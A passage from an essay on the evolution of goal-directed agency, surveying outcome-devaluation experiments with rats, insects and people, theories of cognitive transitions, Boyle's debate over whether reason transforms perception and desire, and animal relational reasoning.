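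In *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, Perez and Dickinson (2019) use "goal-directed" in the narrower sense, for actions that depend on a belief that the action causes an outcome and a desire for that outcome. In Dickinson's test for this, outcome devaluation, an experimenter removes the animal's desire for the outcome without letting the animal learn anything new about the action.

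Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, gave hungry rats two foods, sugar pellets and grain, training them to press a lever for one and providing the other free. The researchers then removed the lever and made some rats ill after they ate the food they had earned, and others ill after they ate the free food, until the rats refused that food. When the lever was returned, pressing it no longer produced anything. Rats that had come to refuse the earned food pressed less than rats that had come to refuse the free food.

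Each part of the design rules out a simpler explanation. No food arrived during the test, so the rats could not have learned to press less by tasting the pellets and finding them disgusting. Both groups had been ill, so feeling unwell or distrusting the experimenters would have affected them equally. In the second of two experiments, the two foods strictly alternated within every session, so the box would have reminded the rats of both. No rat had ever become ill after pressing the lever, so to press less, a rat had to combine two lessons, that pressing brings this food and that this food is now bad. A thermostat's output also changes at once when someone turns down the dial, but the dial acts directly on the control loop, whereas the experimenters affected the rats' pressing only through the food.

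Cues near the food could still explain some of the effect. If the food tray attracts a rat because it signals sugar, it may stop doing so once sugar has made the rat ill, even if the rat doesn't think about what its actions cause. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, separated the two possibilities by training 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. After a single session with sugar solution as the reward, eight rats received an injection that made them ill immediately. The other eight received it six hours later, which in earlier experiments had been too late to put rats off the sugar.

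The next day, with no sugar available, the rats that had become ill right away performed the second action less than the other rats did, but performed the first action just as often. In a further experiment, all the rats became ill right away, and the half that tasted the sugar again before the test also performed the first action less. Balleine and colleagues conclude that the action closest to the reward depends on how strongly nearby cues attract the rat, whereas the more distant action depends on how much the rat has found, by tasting, that it likes the reward. Robert Rescorla had disputed that a second taste was necessary, because his rats pressed less after one illness without it. Balleine and colleagues suggest that this happened because pressing was the last step before the food in his apparatus, whereas their own earlier rats also had to push open a panel.

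A rat that has not yet tasted the sugar again mistakenly works for something that will disgust it, because the value it has stored is out of date. This is a better example of a mistaken internal state than the bacterium's swim towards MeAsp, since the experimenters can identify the stored value and correct it in some rats but not others. The rat's desire is limited, because a person can stop wanting to eat at a restaurant after reading a hygiene report, but these rats had to taste the sugar again before they stopped wanting it. They seem to be intermediate between an animal that only repeats rewarded actions and one that can change its desires by reasoning.

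### Actions and habits

An animal that fails the test may still have the capacity. In a follow-up, Adams gave some rats 100 rewarded presses and others 500. After devaluation, the first group pressed less, but the second pressed as much as rats whose food was still good. The surroundings trigger this habitual pressing regardless of the outcome's current value. Dickinson thinks the change happens because a well-trained rat no longer experiences the connection between how much it presses and how much food it gets, not because of the amount of practice itself.

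This connection depends on the reward schedule. On a ratio schedule, each press has a fixed chance n of producing food, so a rat that presses B times a minute earns Y = nB pellets a minute. On an interval schedule, food becomes available after a delay, as when a flower refills with nectar, and the next press collects it. Perez and Dickinson give a common formula for this, Y = B/(tB + a), where t is the average delay and a depends on the rat's pattern of pressing. With n = 0.05, doubling the rate from 20 to 40 presses a minute doubles the food from one pellet a minute to two. With t = 1 minute and a = 1, the same increase in pressing raises the food only from 0.95 pellets a minute to 0.98.

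The first attempts at devaluation had all used interval schedules and failed. Adams and Dickinson succeeded with a ratio schedule. In a later experiment, Dickinson's team matched the chance that a press would be rewarded on the two schedules, and devaluation still reduced pressing only in the rats trained on the ratio schedule. However, interval training does not always produce habits. Rats that chose between two levers, each producing a different food on an interval schedule, stayed sensitive to devaluation even when tested with one lever.

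Perez and Dickinson have turned this idea into a model. In their simulations, an animal remembers its last twenty 20-second periods and calculates the correlation between its presses and its rewards. A second system strengthens pressing whenever food follows promptly, and the sum of the two systems' outputs controls pressing. Because a correlation can take any value between none and perfect, the animal's knowledge of the lever comes in degrees, and so does the share of its pressing that this knowledge controls. This supports the gradualist only up to a point, because the two systems are still different mechanisms even if they can share control in any proportion.

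Evidence that extended training turns goal-directed actions into habits is mixed. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* says the effect has been replicated repeatedly in animals and humans, while *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* cites a failure to replicate it in animals and reports another in people. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that had worked for alcohol over at least 100 sessions still pressed less for it if they had just had some. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* describes rats whose learning started out insensitive to devaluation, the reverse of the usual order.

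The evidence in humans is weaker. In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues had people press keys for snacks and then let them eat one of the snacks until they were full. Those with three days of training kept pressing for that snack more than those with one day did, but the groups had only 15 and 16 members. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018), de Wit, Kindt and colleagues reported that all five of their attempts to produce habits by overtraining people had failed. In one, 74 students learned to press foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. The experimenters then disconnected one of the electrodes while the students watched. Students with 99 training trials were no more likely to keep pressing the pedal for the disconnected electrode than students with six.

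Some later studies found that some people ignored devaluation after one day of training, and concluded that the task created habits very quickly. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many of these people still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later. They replaced the snacks with money and devalued one outcome by making it cost the participant money. Among 107 students, three days of training produced no more habitual responding than one day, and most students adjusted to the new values. Those who did not were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* reports three further experiments that changed the link between the key and the reward instead of the reward's value, and three days of training did not produce habits in those either.

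These failures cast doubt on how easily repetition turns human actions into habits, not on the original result with moderately trained rats. They also make passing the test more informative than failing it, because an animal that keeps working may be acting out of habit or may still want the reward.

### Which animals pass

Perez and Dickinson list rats, monkeys and humans as having passed the test. Mice belong on the list too, because untreated mice in *Chronic corticosterone administration induces negative valence and impairs positive valence behaviors* pressed less after an hour of free access to the food they had been earning.

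Some insects pass a related test. *What Is Learned in Pavlovian Conditioning in Crickets* describes crickets that learned in four trials, after three days without water, that an odour signalled water. Once they had drunk their fill, they no longer preferred the odour. After extended training, they kept preferring it even when not thirsty, much like Adams's rats. Honeybees likewise respond less to an odour that signals sugar once experimenters have paired the sugar with bitter quinine. But the crickets and bees had learned what an odour predicts, not what their own actions achieve, so they showed only part of what the rats did.

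Bumblebees may go further. University of Oulu's *Bumble bees show spontaneous problem-solving in study published in Science* (2026) announced that bees had solved a new problem without training on the solution. Bees that had learned to associate blue with a reward moved a ball and climbed it to reach a blue flower. According to KEYT, a news station, they still succeeded when they could not see the flower from where the ball started, so they were not just pushing it towards something blue. The lead researcher, Olli Loukola, called this true goal-directed behaviour. A devaluation test would strengthen the case. If bees learned elsewhere that blue flowers were now bitter and then left the ball alone, that would indicate that bees move the ball to get the reward.

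### Where the kind is supposed to change

Levin's sequence of growing goals is continuous, but other theorists divide the history of minds into stages. In *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, Barron, Halina and Klein (2023) summarise two of the best-known schemes, by Daniel Dennett and by Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka, and propose a third. The psychologist Michael Tomasello has proposed a fourth.

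| Scheme | Stages, from earliest to latest | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Dennett | Darwinian, Skinnerian, Popperian and Gregorian creatures | How a creature comes by better behaviour |
| Ginsburg and Jablonka | Learning with neurons, simple associative learning, unlimited associative learning, imagination, symbols | What an animal can learn |
| Tomasello | Goal-directed, intentional, rational and shared agency | How an animal decides and checks its own actions |
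| Barron and colleagues | Decentralised, centralised, recurrent, laminated and reflective nervous systems | How information flows through the nervous system |

Dennett's Darwinian creatures can adapt only by natural selection, over generations. Skinnerian creatures also learn from the consequences of their actions. Popperian creatures first try out actions in an internal model, so they can reject a harmful one without taking it. Gregorian creatures add language and what they learn from one another. Outcome devaluation bears directly on the step from Skinnerian to Popperian creatures. Adams and Dickinson's rats pressed a lever less straight away once the pellets it delivered had been devalued, whereas a purely Skinnerian rat would first have to press the lever and get an unpleasant pellet.

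If extended training does make rats insensitive to devaluation, though, the same rat can be Popperian about a lever in its first week and Skinnerian about it later. The labels then fit pieces of behaviour better than species. Some animals may also be intermediates. The rats that had to taste the sugar again had learned what their actions led to but could not update its value without experience. Barron and colleagues credit insects with an elementary ability to predict the results of their own movements. When a fly turns, the whole scene sweeps across its eyes, and its brain can use a copy of the turning command to cancel the sweep, which amounts to modelling the next fraction of a second. Cancelling an expected sensation isn't yet choosing between two imagined futures, although a gradualist can say that planning only lengthens the forecast.

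### Unlimited associative learning

Ginsburg and Jablonka place an important change in how animals learn. An animal with simple associative learning can connect a smell or a movement with a reward. One with unlimited associative learning can learn about new combinations of features and new sequences of actions, build on what it has already learned, and revise what it has learned about their value. They find evidence of unlimited associative learning in most vertebrates, some arthropods and some molluscs, such as octopuses. They also argue that it made conscious experience possible, which is a separate claim, since tests of learning don't measure experience.

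A puzzle called patterning shows how learning about combinations can differ in kind from learning about single signals. Food follows a light alone or a tone alone, but not the two together. Suppose an animal learns a strength for the light, a, and one for the tone, b, adds up the strengths of whatever is present, and responds if the total exceeds a positive threshold θ. To respond to each signal alone but not to both, it needs a > θ, b > θ and a + b < θ. No amount of training can meet all three conditions, because if a and b each exceed θ, their sum does too. The animal can solve the puzzle if it has one extra cell that fires only when the light and the tone occur together, with a strength that can be negative. With a = b = 2, θ = 1 and a strength of −4 for the extra cell, the total is 2 for each signal alone and 0 for both.

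This new capacity comes from a very small change in anatomy. It is still far from unlimited learning, but there are intermediate steps. An animal that detects 20 features has 20 things to learn about if it takes them one at a time. It has 210 if it can also treat each pair as a separate signal, 1,350 if it can treat triples that way as well, and 1,048,575 if it can use every combination. Evolution could have added capacity at any point along this series, and no animal's learning is literally unlimited.

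Living animals seem able to have some of the abilities in the bundle without the others. Barron and colleagues cite reports of associative learning in sea anemones, which have no brain. Worms with small brains can solve patterning problems and learn that a signal matters only in some contexts. Insects can also learn about events separated in time. Gradualists therefore have good reason to doubt that the whole bundle arrived at once. But this doesn't show that each ability arose gradually, since an animal that can't detect the light and tone together can't even partly solve the patterning problem.

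### Feedback loops that set other loops' targets

In *The Evolution of Agency*, Tomasello describes every type of agent as built on feedback control. Each agent pursues a goal, decides how best to pursue it in the present situation and monitors whether the action is working. He assigns goal-directed agency to early vertebrates, intentional agency to early mammals, rational agency to early apes and shared agency to early humans. OpenEvo's *Tomasello’s Feedback Control Model for understanding the evolution of agency* adds a group below these, animals that move but are not agents. So Tomasello, unlike Levin, allows for a first agent.

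In *Agency and Cognitive Development* (2024), Tomasello applies the same stages to childhood and describes the new capacities more precisely. He argues that newborns already act towards goals but represent only what is actual. At 9 to 12 months they begin to imagine possibilities and other people's perspectives. At three or four years they start to think about their own thinking and to grasp what must be so or what one ought to do. He argues that learning alone cannot explain this order, because what children can learn depends on their age. This is evidence that the capacities mature, but it is weaker evidence for when our ancestors acquired them. A change spread over three months or a year also leaves plenty of time for intermediate forms.

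Insects raise a further problem for reading Tomasello's list as a history of all animals. Their ancestors separated from ours before vertebrates existed. If bumblebees really pursue goals in his sense, that kind of agency either predates vertebrates or evolved more than once. His typology covers only human ancestors, so it is compatible with both possibilities, but both weaken the case that agency began with early vertebrates.

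Because each of Tomasello's agents is a feedback system, a gradualist can treat the higher types as feedback loops that adjust other feedback loops. Suppose that a second controller lowers a thermostat's set point by half a degree for every pound by which the weekly heating bill exceeds £30. With a bill of £36, the set point falls from 20 °C to 17 °C. The first loop still controls the temperature, but the second now determines the target. The second loop is the same kind of mechanism as the first, but together they can balance warmth against money, which neither could do alone. The £30 limit is still set from outside, however, and adding a third loop to adjust it would only raise the same question about the third loop's target.

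In *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026) call these possibilities goal-directedness, goal-switching and goal-generating, and add a fourth level at which the agent itself determines its acts. In their model, beliefs and desires set the targets for feedback control. The system comes to rest when it reaches a target and moves again when the target changes. They argue that these changes must follow their own laws, which the laws of the system's parts do not determine. Stacking feedback loops readily explains goal-switching. Whether it can also explain goal-generating depends on what counts as a new goal, because the bill-watching thermostat may settle on 17.3 °C, a target nobody chose, while still serving the budget it was given.

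### Changes in the nervous system

Barron and colleagues see a problem with identifying evolutionary transitions by listing impressive capacities. If a capacity was useful when it appeared, ordinary natural selection explains it and no special transition is needed. If it was useful only for what it later made possible, its evolution is unexplained, because natural selection cannot favor a trait for its future benefits. They therefore define a transition as a change in how information flows through the nervous system that alters which capacities can evolve afterwards.

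In a hydra, a small relative of jellyfish, a net of nerve cells without a centre links sensors to nearby muscles. A flatworm has a brain that collects information from the senses and sends commands to the body. In insects, signals also loop back from later stages of processing to affect earlier ones. Vertebrates and cephalopods have several such looping systems working on the same information in parallel, an arrangement Barron and colleagues call laminated. In mammals, for instance, one system selects a goal while another refines the movements needed to reach it. The last arrangement, which they find in humans, can represent and change its own flow of information.

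Barron and colleagues suggest that each change began as a more efficient way of doing an old job. Connecting ten parts of a body directly to one another takes 45 links, but connecting each to a central hub takes ten. An eleventh part then needs one new link instead of ten. The first animals with a hub may have done nothing their ancestors couldn't do. But the hub also brought together information from different senses, and later generations could evolve ways of learning from the combination. This resembles the biased version of the one-bit model, in which a new state becomes available long before anything uses it. Barron and colleagues describe how these changes could have happened, since brains do not fossilise.

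The step to looping circuits fits the one-bit model especially well. Let x be the difference in activity between two groups of neurons that each excite themselves and inhibit the other, and let w be the strength of these connections. A common simplified model is

dx/dt = −x + tanh(wx)

where tanh is an S-shaped function that keeps the neurons' activity within limits. For small x this is approximately (w − 1)x − (w³/3)x³, which has the same form as rx − x³ with r = w − 1. If w is below 1, any difference dies away. If w is 1.25, the circuit rests at about 0.71 or −0.71 and can hold a signal after the signal has gone. Barron and colleagues describe activity reverberating in this way in insect brains and say that it makes new types of working memory possible. A lineage could therefore acquire such a memory by strengthening connections it already had.

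Barron and colleagues already accept much of what a gradualist would reply. They write that transitions need not be "sudden, or inevitable, or dramatic", and note that nematode worms already have some looping connections, although signals in their brains flow mostly one way. Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition*, adds an earlier "transition zero", in which unspecialised cells in early animals coordinated their behaviour before there were neurons. Some cells then specialised in coordinating the rest, and these later formed nervous tissue.

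This gives the gradualist intermediates in coordination at the point where the series of nervous systems used to begin. Nejad Kourki deliberately uses "coordination" instead of "cognition" so that biologists can trace the change without first deciding which organisms think. But a sheet of cells that contracts together may be a simple version of what a nervous system does for a body without being a simple version of what a rat does when it leaves a lever alone after the reward has been devalued. To connect the two, researchers would need devaluation tests on animals with simpler nervous systems than a cricket's, starting with those that can learn by association, such as sea anemones.

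## Whether reasoning changes the capacities it builds on

A rat that stops working for devalued food has adjusted its actions to its desires, but nothing suggests that it asks, as people can, whether it has good reason to want the food. On a view like Tomasello's, such reasoning is a further level of feedback control that supervises older ones. The philosopher Matthew Boyle thinks this picture misdescribes the lower levels as well as the top one. If he is right, even the hunger we seem to share with other animals is a different thing in us.

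### Two accounts of hunger

Suppose a hungry dog and a hungry woman both smell a sausage. The dog eats it. The woman asks herself whether to eat it, remembers that it belongs to her flatmate, and leaves it alone. On what Boyle calls an additive theory, the woman smells the sausage and wants it just as the dog does, but she also has a separate capacity to monitor her perceptions and desires and to overrule them. A scientist could therefore give a full account of her hunger without mentioning reasons, and then add an account of her reasoning.

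On a transformative theory, the woman's hunger is different in kind because, in feeling it, she sees eating as something she has a reason to do. This holds even when she eats without thinking, because someone can ask her why she is eating, and she can answer or realise that she has no good answer. *Essentially Rational Animals* (Boyle 2012) describes a tradition going back at least to Aristotle on which reason transforms all the main powers of the mind, rather than only adding a new power or extending the existing ones.

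As McLear (2022) points out in *Rationality*, the philosopher Johann Gottfried von Herder held a similar view in 1772. He thought that language set humans apart, and that they stood above other animals not "in levels of more or less, but in kind". But a century later Darwin wrote that the mental difference between humans and the higher animals "certainly is one of degree and not of kind". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition* places this thesis at the root of modern research on animal minds.

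### Boyle's argument against additive theories

In *Additive Theories of Rationality* (2012), Boyle raises two problems, each modelled on a classic objection to Descartes. Descartes took mind and body to be separate things, and then had trouble explaining how they affect each other and how they make up one person. Boyle's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. On an additive theory, a person's perceptions and desires are intrinsically independent of her ability to reason.
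2. Such perceptions and desires could affect her reasoning only as outside events, much as a noise interrupts a conversation.
3. But she can treat what she sees as a reason to believe something, and what she wants as a reason to act.
4. Her reasoning part would also be overseeing the desires of an animal, and would be entitled to say only that "it" is hungry.
5. But she is entitled to say "I am hungry".
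6. So additive theories are false.

The second and third premises express what Boyle calls the interaction problem. An additive theorist can deny the second premise. A judge can use a witness's testimony as evidence even if the witness knows no law, and reasoning could likewise start from what perception like a dog's registers, such as a sausage on the table. Boyle's defenders can answer that a judge needs grounds for trusting a witness, whereas the woman doesn't check her eyesight before believing that the sausage is there. But this may only mean that people rely on perception by default when they reason, as one would expect if reasoning is a supervisory process that evolved to work quickly.

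The fourth and fifth premises express the unity problem, the question of how reflection and desire can form a single mind. They seem to depend on "I" referring to the part that reasons. If "I" refers to the whole animal, the same woman is hungry and wonders whether to eat, just as the same person digests lunch and reads the newspaper afterwards.

A defender of Boyle can argue that hunger differs from digestion. A person offered a second helping usually decides whether she wants it by thinking about the food, whereas an independent monitor would have to inspect her internal state. This is a good point about some desires, but a woman who is giving up smoking may discover a craving by noticing it, and may well describe it as something that happens to her. The additive theory describes her craving rather well, so Boyle's argument is stronger against the claim that all human desire is additive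 than for the claim that none is.

### Shared circuits and shared mistakes

Additive theorists can also appeal to biology. In the Ponzo illusion, two equal bars lie across a pair of converging lines, and the bar nearer to where the lines would meet looks longer. Monkeys judge the bars as if they see the illusion too, and people go on seeing it after they have measured the bars. An additive theory explains both facts by saying that old visual machinery makes the bars look unequal, and that reasoning can correct what people believe about the bars but not how they look. If reasoning had changed what seeing is, one might have expected the illusion to disappear once people knew the bars were equal.

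The philosopher James Conant, whom McLear quotes, accepts that another animal's senses might be "physiologically indistinguishable" from ours but still holds that the capacities differ. The same movement of an eyelid can be a blink or a wink, and nobody can tell which from the eyelid alone. Similarly, the same visual circuits might help a monkey get around and help a person find out what is true. A person can say that one bar looks longer but isn't, and give the measurement as her reason.

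This reply defends the transformative theory against physiological objections, but if any shared circuit or mistake is compatible with a difference in kind, the evidence for that difference has to come from elsewhere. The obvious source is behaviour, where the answer varies with the capacity. Knowing the lengths of the bars in the Ponzo illusion does not change how they look, which fits an additive account of that part of vision. But a hygiene report can change what someone wants to eat, so reasoning seems to affect desire more than it affects the illusion.

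### Animal perception and creeping rationalism

*Transformative Theories of Rationality*, a talk at Washington University in St. Louis, objected that if reason transforms perception, it is not obvious that a dog perceives anything. According to the talk, rational animals both gain knowledge from perception and reflect on it, but a dog that sees a sausage could do the first without the second. The speaker argued that if other animals do not perceive in precisely our sense, they do not perceive at all. Since some of them clearly do perceive, the speaker concluded that the transformative theory must be false.

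A transformative theorist can reply that human and canine perception are two kinds of perception, just as equilateral and scalene triangles are two kinds of triangle. Both are triangles in the same sense, yet neither is a plain triangle with something added. This is a fair answer to the charge that the theory implies dogs do not perceive. However, it requires a sense of "perceive" that covers both dogs and humans, and McLear takes Boyle's theory to imply that there is no single sense in which a person and an ape both perceive the fruit on a tree. A transformative theorist who accepts a shared sense concedes something to the additive side, because additive theorists can then describe what the two kinds of perception have in common without mentioning reason.

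Hegarty (2025), in *Transformative Rationality and the Problem of 'Creeping Rationalism'*, raises a different worry, about where the transformation stops. The theories he discusses hold that natural science cannot completely explain rational capacities, because rational states justify one another and science has no concepts for justification. Some defenders of these theories count a capacity as rational if it makes sense to ask "Why?" about some of its exercises. But it makes sense to ask someone why she is walking somewhere or holding her breath. By this test, walking and breathing are rational capacities, so physiology could not completely explain them. That conclusion is implausible, and the problem may also extend to bodily processes that are not actions.

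A natural response is that reason transforms only some acts of breathing. Physiology explains how the diaphragm moves, and a reason explains why a woman held her breath as she passed a rubbish lorry. But this leaves the capacity to breathe the same with or without reason, as additive theorists say. Hegarty considers several ways to limit the transformation and argues that the promising ones are either circular or conflict with the transformative theory's core commitments.

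McLear's moderate theory avoids much of this trouble. He separates three commitments that Boyle's theory combines:

- No addition: reason is not simply added to an independent stock of other capacities.
- Individuation: in a rational animal, one cannot say what sensing, desiring and feeling are without referring to reason.
- Actualisation: having reason affects when those capacities operate, or what their content is.

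The moderate theory keeps the first and third and drops the second. On this view, a woman's hunger is the same capacity as a dog's, but unlike a dog, she can want a vegetarian sausage because of an argument about animal welfare. McLear attributes this view to Kant and finds its basis in attention, which a rational animal can control for reasons. An additive theorist might wonder how much disagreement remains, since reasoning that supervises perception and desire can also change them. McLear rules out reasoning that only approves or rejects finished perceptions and desires.

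### Catching a ball

Fast bodily skills look like the hardest case for a transformative theory, because they leave no time to think. In *Transformative Embodied Cognition*, Ward tries to combine the theory with embodied cognitive science, which explains mental abilities by how a body interacts with its surroundings and puts less emphasis on calculation in the head.

The standard example is a baseball fielder running to catch a high ball. She could in principle calculate where it will land from its speed and the laws of physics, but she can also simply watch how fast it seems to rise. Suppose a batter hits a ball upwards at 20 metres a second and forwards at 15. If gravity is 10 metres per second squared and there is no air resistance, the ball lands after four seconds, 60 metres away. The table gives the ball's height divided by its horizontal distance from a stationary fielder, which measures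 how steeply she has to look up.

| Fielder's distance from the batter | After 1 second | After 2 seconds | After 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 metres | 0.43 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 60 metres | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 70 metres | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

When a fielder is in the right place to catch a ball, it appears to her to rise at a constant rate. If the rise speeds up, she is too close and needs only to back away. If it slows down, she is too far away and needs only to run in. This is a feedback loop with a set point of zero acceleration, and it involves no prediction of where the ball will land.

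The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus treated such skills as a "ground floor" that we share with animals and infants, with reasoning on the storeys above. John McDowell disagreed, holding that adult human perception and action always involve the concepts people use when they give reasons. Ward accepts Dreyfus's emphasis on the body but classes his view as additive. He compares additive reason to the frosting on a cupcake and transformative reason to chocolate baked into it. When Ward and a dog called Nelly leap for the same frisbee, they are in one sense doing the same thing, but growing up in a culture has changed the structure of his skill, so that the meanings he responds to are ones people can communicate and negotiate.

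The fielder's game supports this to some extent. Her catch puts the batter out only because of rules that people made and could change, and no dog catches a ball in order to put someone out. The rules can even affect how she runs. If she has to throw to home plate afterwards, she may drop back a little so that she is moving forwards when she catches the ball. An additive theorist can answer that another loop has slightly changed the running loop's target, much as a heating budget changes a thermostat's setting. Ward's case would be stronger if people who had the same aim but understood the game differently also responded differently to the same movement of the ball.

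### Relations between relations

Boyle's claim is hard to test because it is about what perceiving and desiring are. In *Darwin's mistake*, Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) make a claim about human minds that experiments can address. They argue that the biological continuity between humans and other animals hides an equally deep discontinuity between their minds, because only humans reason about relations between relations. They compare humans and other animals with Newell's "physical symbol system", an idealised machine that builds structured expressions out of symbols and transforms them by rules, and find a sharp break in how closely the two approach it.

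When older children are given the analogy "duck is to duckling as tiger is to what?", they answer "cub". Preschool children often say "duckling", which looks more like the items in the question. To get it right, a child has to notice how the duckling is related to the duck and then find something related to the tiger in the same way.

One test for animals, relational matching-to-sample, uses no words. The animal sees a sample pair, such as two circles, and chooses between two other pairs, such as two squares and a triangle with a star. The squares are correct because they are alike, as the circles are. If the sample is a circle and a cross, the triangle and star are correct. The choices share no shapes with the sample, so the animal cannot succeed by looking for a familiar shape. *Same/Different Concept Learning by Capuchin Monkeys in Matching-to-Sample Tasks* explains that judging whether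 two items are the same takes only a first-order relation. Pigeons can learn to make that judgment and apply it to new pictures, according to *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals*.

However, an animal may take a shortcut by responding to how varied a display is. Entropy can measure this variety, as Conant and Ashby used it to do for the outcomes of regulation. Sixteen identical icons have an entropy of 0 bits and sixteen different ones have 4. Fifteen identical icons and one odd one have only 0.34, so an animal guided by variety would probably treat that display as "same". With pairs, two matching items have 0 bits and two different items have 1, so an animal could pass the relational test by matching similarly varied displays. Whether that counts as comparing relations is partly a matter of definition, but the shortcut would not help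 anyone with ducks and tigers.

The strongest evidence against Penn and colleagues comes from a chimpanzee named Sarah, who solved analogies that variety cannot explain. According to *Feature- versus rule-based generalization in rats, pigeons and humans*, she completed some analogies between geometric figures and others based on what objects are for, such as "lock is to key as tin is to tin opener", and she also constructed analogies in later experiments. Penn and colleagues replied that the results needed replication and a closer look at how Sarah solved the problems. That is reasonable for results from one animal, and it still applies to the functional analogies in particular.

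Sarah was also unusual because her trainers had taught her to communicate with plastic tokens, including tokens for "same" and "different". In *Taking symbols for granted*, Lupyan (2008) accepts that other animals do not handle relations as humans do, but asks whether external symbols produce the difference. If they do, Sarah's success may show what a chimpanzee's brain can do with some human symbols, and the gap between humans and other animals would be partly cultural. This fits Herder's emphasis on language and Ward's on upbringing.

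Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, suggests that animals might reason better about relations if they first had the experiences that prepare children to do so, though nobody yet knows what those experiences are. Some support came later from two hooded crows that learned to match cards by colour, shape and number, then passed the relational test without training on it. But the test used pairs of items that were either the same or different, so the crows may have matched the pairs by how varied the items were.

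Researchers have avoided the shortcut with spatial tasks, in which an animal that finds a reward at one place in a row has to look in the corresponding place in another row. In *Spontaneous relational and object similarity in wild bumblebees* (2022), bumblebees given such a task chose by relative position without training. This is good evidence that insects notice relations but weaker evidence of analogy, because the bees may simply carry a first-order relation, such as "the middle one", from one row to the next.

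Crows have also provided evidence about nested structure, another supposed mark of human thought. In *Recursive sequence generation in crows* (2022), two carrion crows learned to peck four brackets on a screen in a nested order, with one pair inside the other. A bird would get this right by chance about 4% of the time. The researchers then showed them pairs that had never appeared together and rewarded any order of pecks, to see whether the birds would nest these too.

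The crows did so more often than chance would predict, but *Sequences and animal intelligence* (2025) gives a simpler explanation, taken from Rey and Fagot. During training, the two symbols that came last always had a border, so the crows could have learned to avoid bordered symbols at the start. That leaves the two opening brackets for the first two pecks. If the second peck is on "(", habit leads to ")", and only "]" remains. The crow could therefore produce the nested sequence without ever representing one pair as lying inside another.

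Many animals detect relations, but the evidence so far that any of them compares relations with one another comes from very few individuals or from tests that can be passed in simpler ways. Even if Penn and colleagues are right, Boyle could still be wrong, because a new system for comparing relations could work on unchanged perceptions and desires, as an additive theory would predict.

### Whether a transformation can be gradual

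A gap between living species is poor evidence of a sudden change. *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008), a reply to Penn and colleagues, argues that human minds look discontinuous with others because all our closest hominid relatives are extinct. If we could still test Neanderthals and earlier hominids, some might solve a few of the analogy problems given to the chimpanzee Sarah and fail the rest. The paper also argues that it is premature to trace every difference to a single trait.

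Some defenders of a difference in kind welcome intermediate cases. Woodward (2024) argues that humans repurpose psychological capacities found across the animal kingdom, and that this still produces a difference in kind, the potential to become rational. Vogler (2024), in *The Intellectual Animal*, finds in Aquinas a transformative theory that does not require a rigid, easily identified boundary between humans and other animals. Hegarty's *Practically Rational Animals* proposes a middle position based on birds that bend wire into hooks. Such a bird has to represent a hook that does not exist yet and combine that representation with its goal. Hegarty argues that to do this, the bird must represent itself in a simple, nonconceptual way.

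McLear's moderate theory fits a gradual history most easily. Reasoning could have affected what our ancestors ate before it affected what they feared, and each effect could have been small at first. Boyle's stronger theory is harder to fit, because it makes the nature of every main capacity depend on reason. An ancestor with a little reason would have had hunger, sight and fear that were all slightly of a new kind, and it is unclear what that means.

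Newborn babies raise the same difficulty, since they are hungry long before they can reason. If a baby's hunger becomes rational as she grows up, then the same capacity existed first without reason, as the moderate theory allows. If it is rational from the start because she will one day reason, then a potential she cannot yet use makes it different in kind from a newborn chimpanzee's hunger. A defender of the strong theory can accept this and still hold that the potential evolved gradually, and that for some of our ancestors there was no definite answer to whether they had it.

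A transformation of the mind is compatible with gradual evolution, although the moderate version explains the intermediate stages better. Such a transformation conflicts with the idea that complex goal-directedness is only more of the simple kind.

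## What turns a goal-seeking system into a self

When a woman says "I am hungry", "I" refers to one thing. Yet she consists of trillions of cells, most of which regulate their own salts and sugars with little help from her brain. Boyle's unity problem was how reflection and desire can belong to a single mind. A similar question arises at the level of cells, about how small feedback loops can together form a single thing that has goals. Theorists have proposed several ingredients, which produce selves in different senses of the word.

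### A boundary that something maintains

A hungry lobster does not eat its own claws. Dennett (1989), in *The Origins of Selves*, takes this restraint as the mark of a minimal self. A rock also has an edge, but nothing in the rock works to maintain it. Dennett identifies the minimal self with the lobster's organisation, which distinguishes one part of the world from the rest, controls it and preserves it, and not with the lobster's body or anything inside it.

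A system can distinguish itself from other things without any part being in charge. The immune system distinguishes the body from intruders by the shapes of molecules, although none of its cells has a plan for the overall response or a description of the intruders. It also makes mistakes, such as attacking the body's own tissue.

Dennett's rule of thumb is "You are what you control and care for", which lets the boundary of the self extend beyond the skin to include a hermit crab's borrowed shell or a beaver's dam. He admits that every word of the rule needs refining. For example, a driver controls a hire car she doesn't care about, and a father cares for a grown-up daughter he doesn't control.

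The standard is also low. Dennett accepts that a fairly simple robot could meet it by retreating from danger and recharging its battery. On Moreno and Mossio's organisational account, such a robot would still have no goals of its own, because it makes none of its own parts.

### Goals and memories that belong to no part

When a rat learns to press a lever for sugar, cells in its paw touch the lever and cells on its tongue detect the sugar. No single cell does both, so we naturally say that the rat learned the connection, not its paw or tongue. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* makes this a test of selfhood. By this test, a self pursues goals, has memories that combine what happened to different parts, and is what rewards and punishments act on, all on a larger scale than any part could manage alone.

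Levin thinks tissues pass at least the first part of the test. As a tadpole turns into a frog, its eyes, nostrils and jaws move to new positions. His group made tadpoles with these organs in the wrong places, and most still became largely normal frogs. The organs took unusual routes, sometimes overshot and came back, and stopped when the face was correctly arranged. The layout of a face is far too large to be the set point of a single cell.

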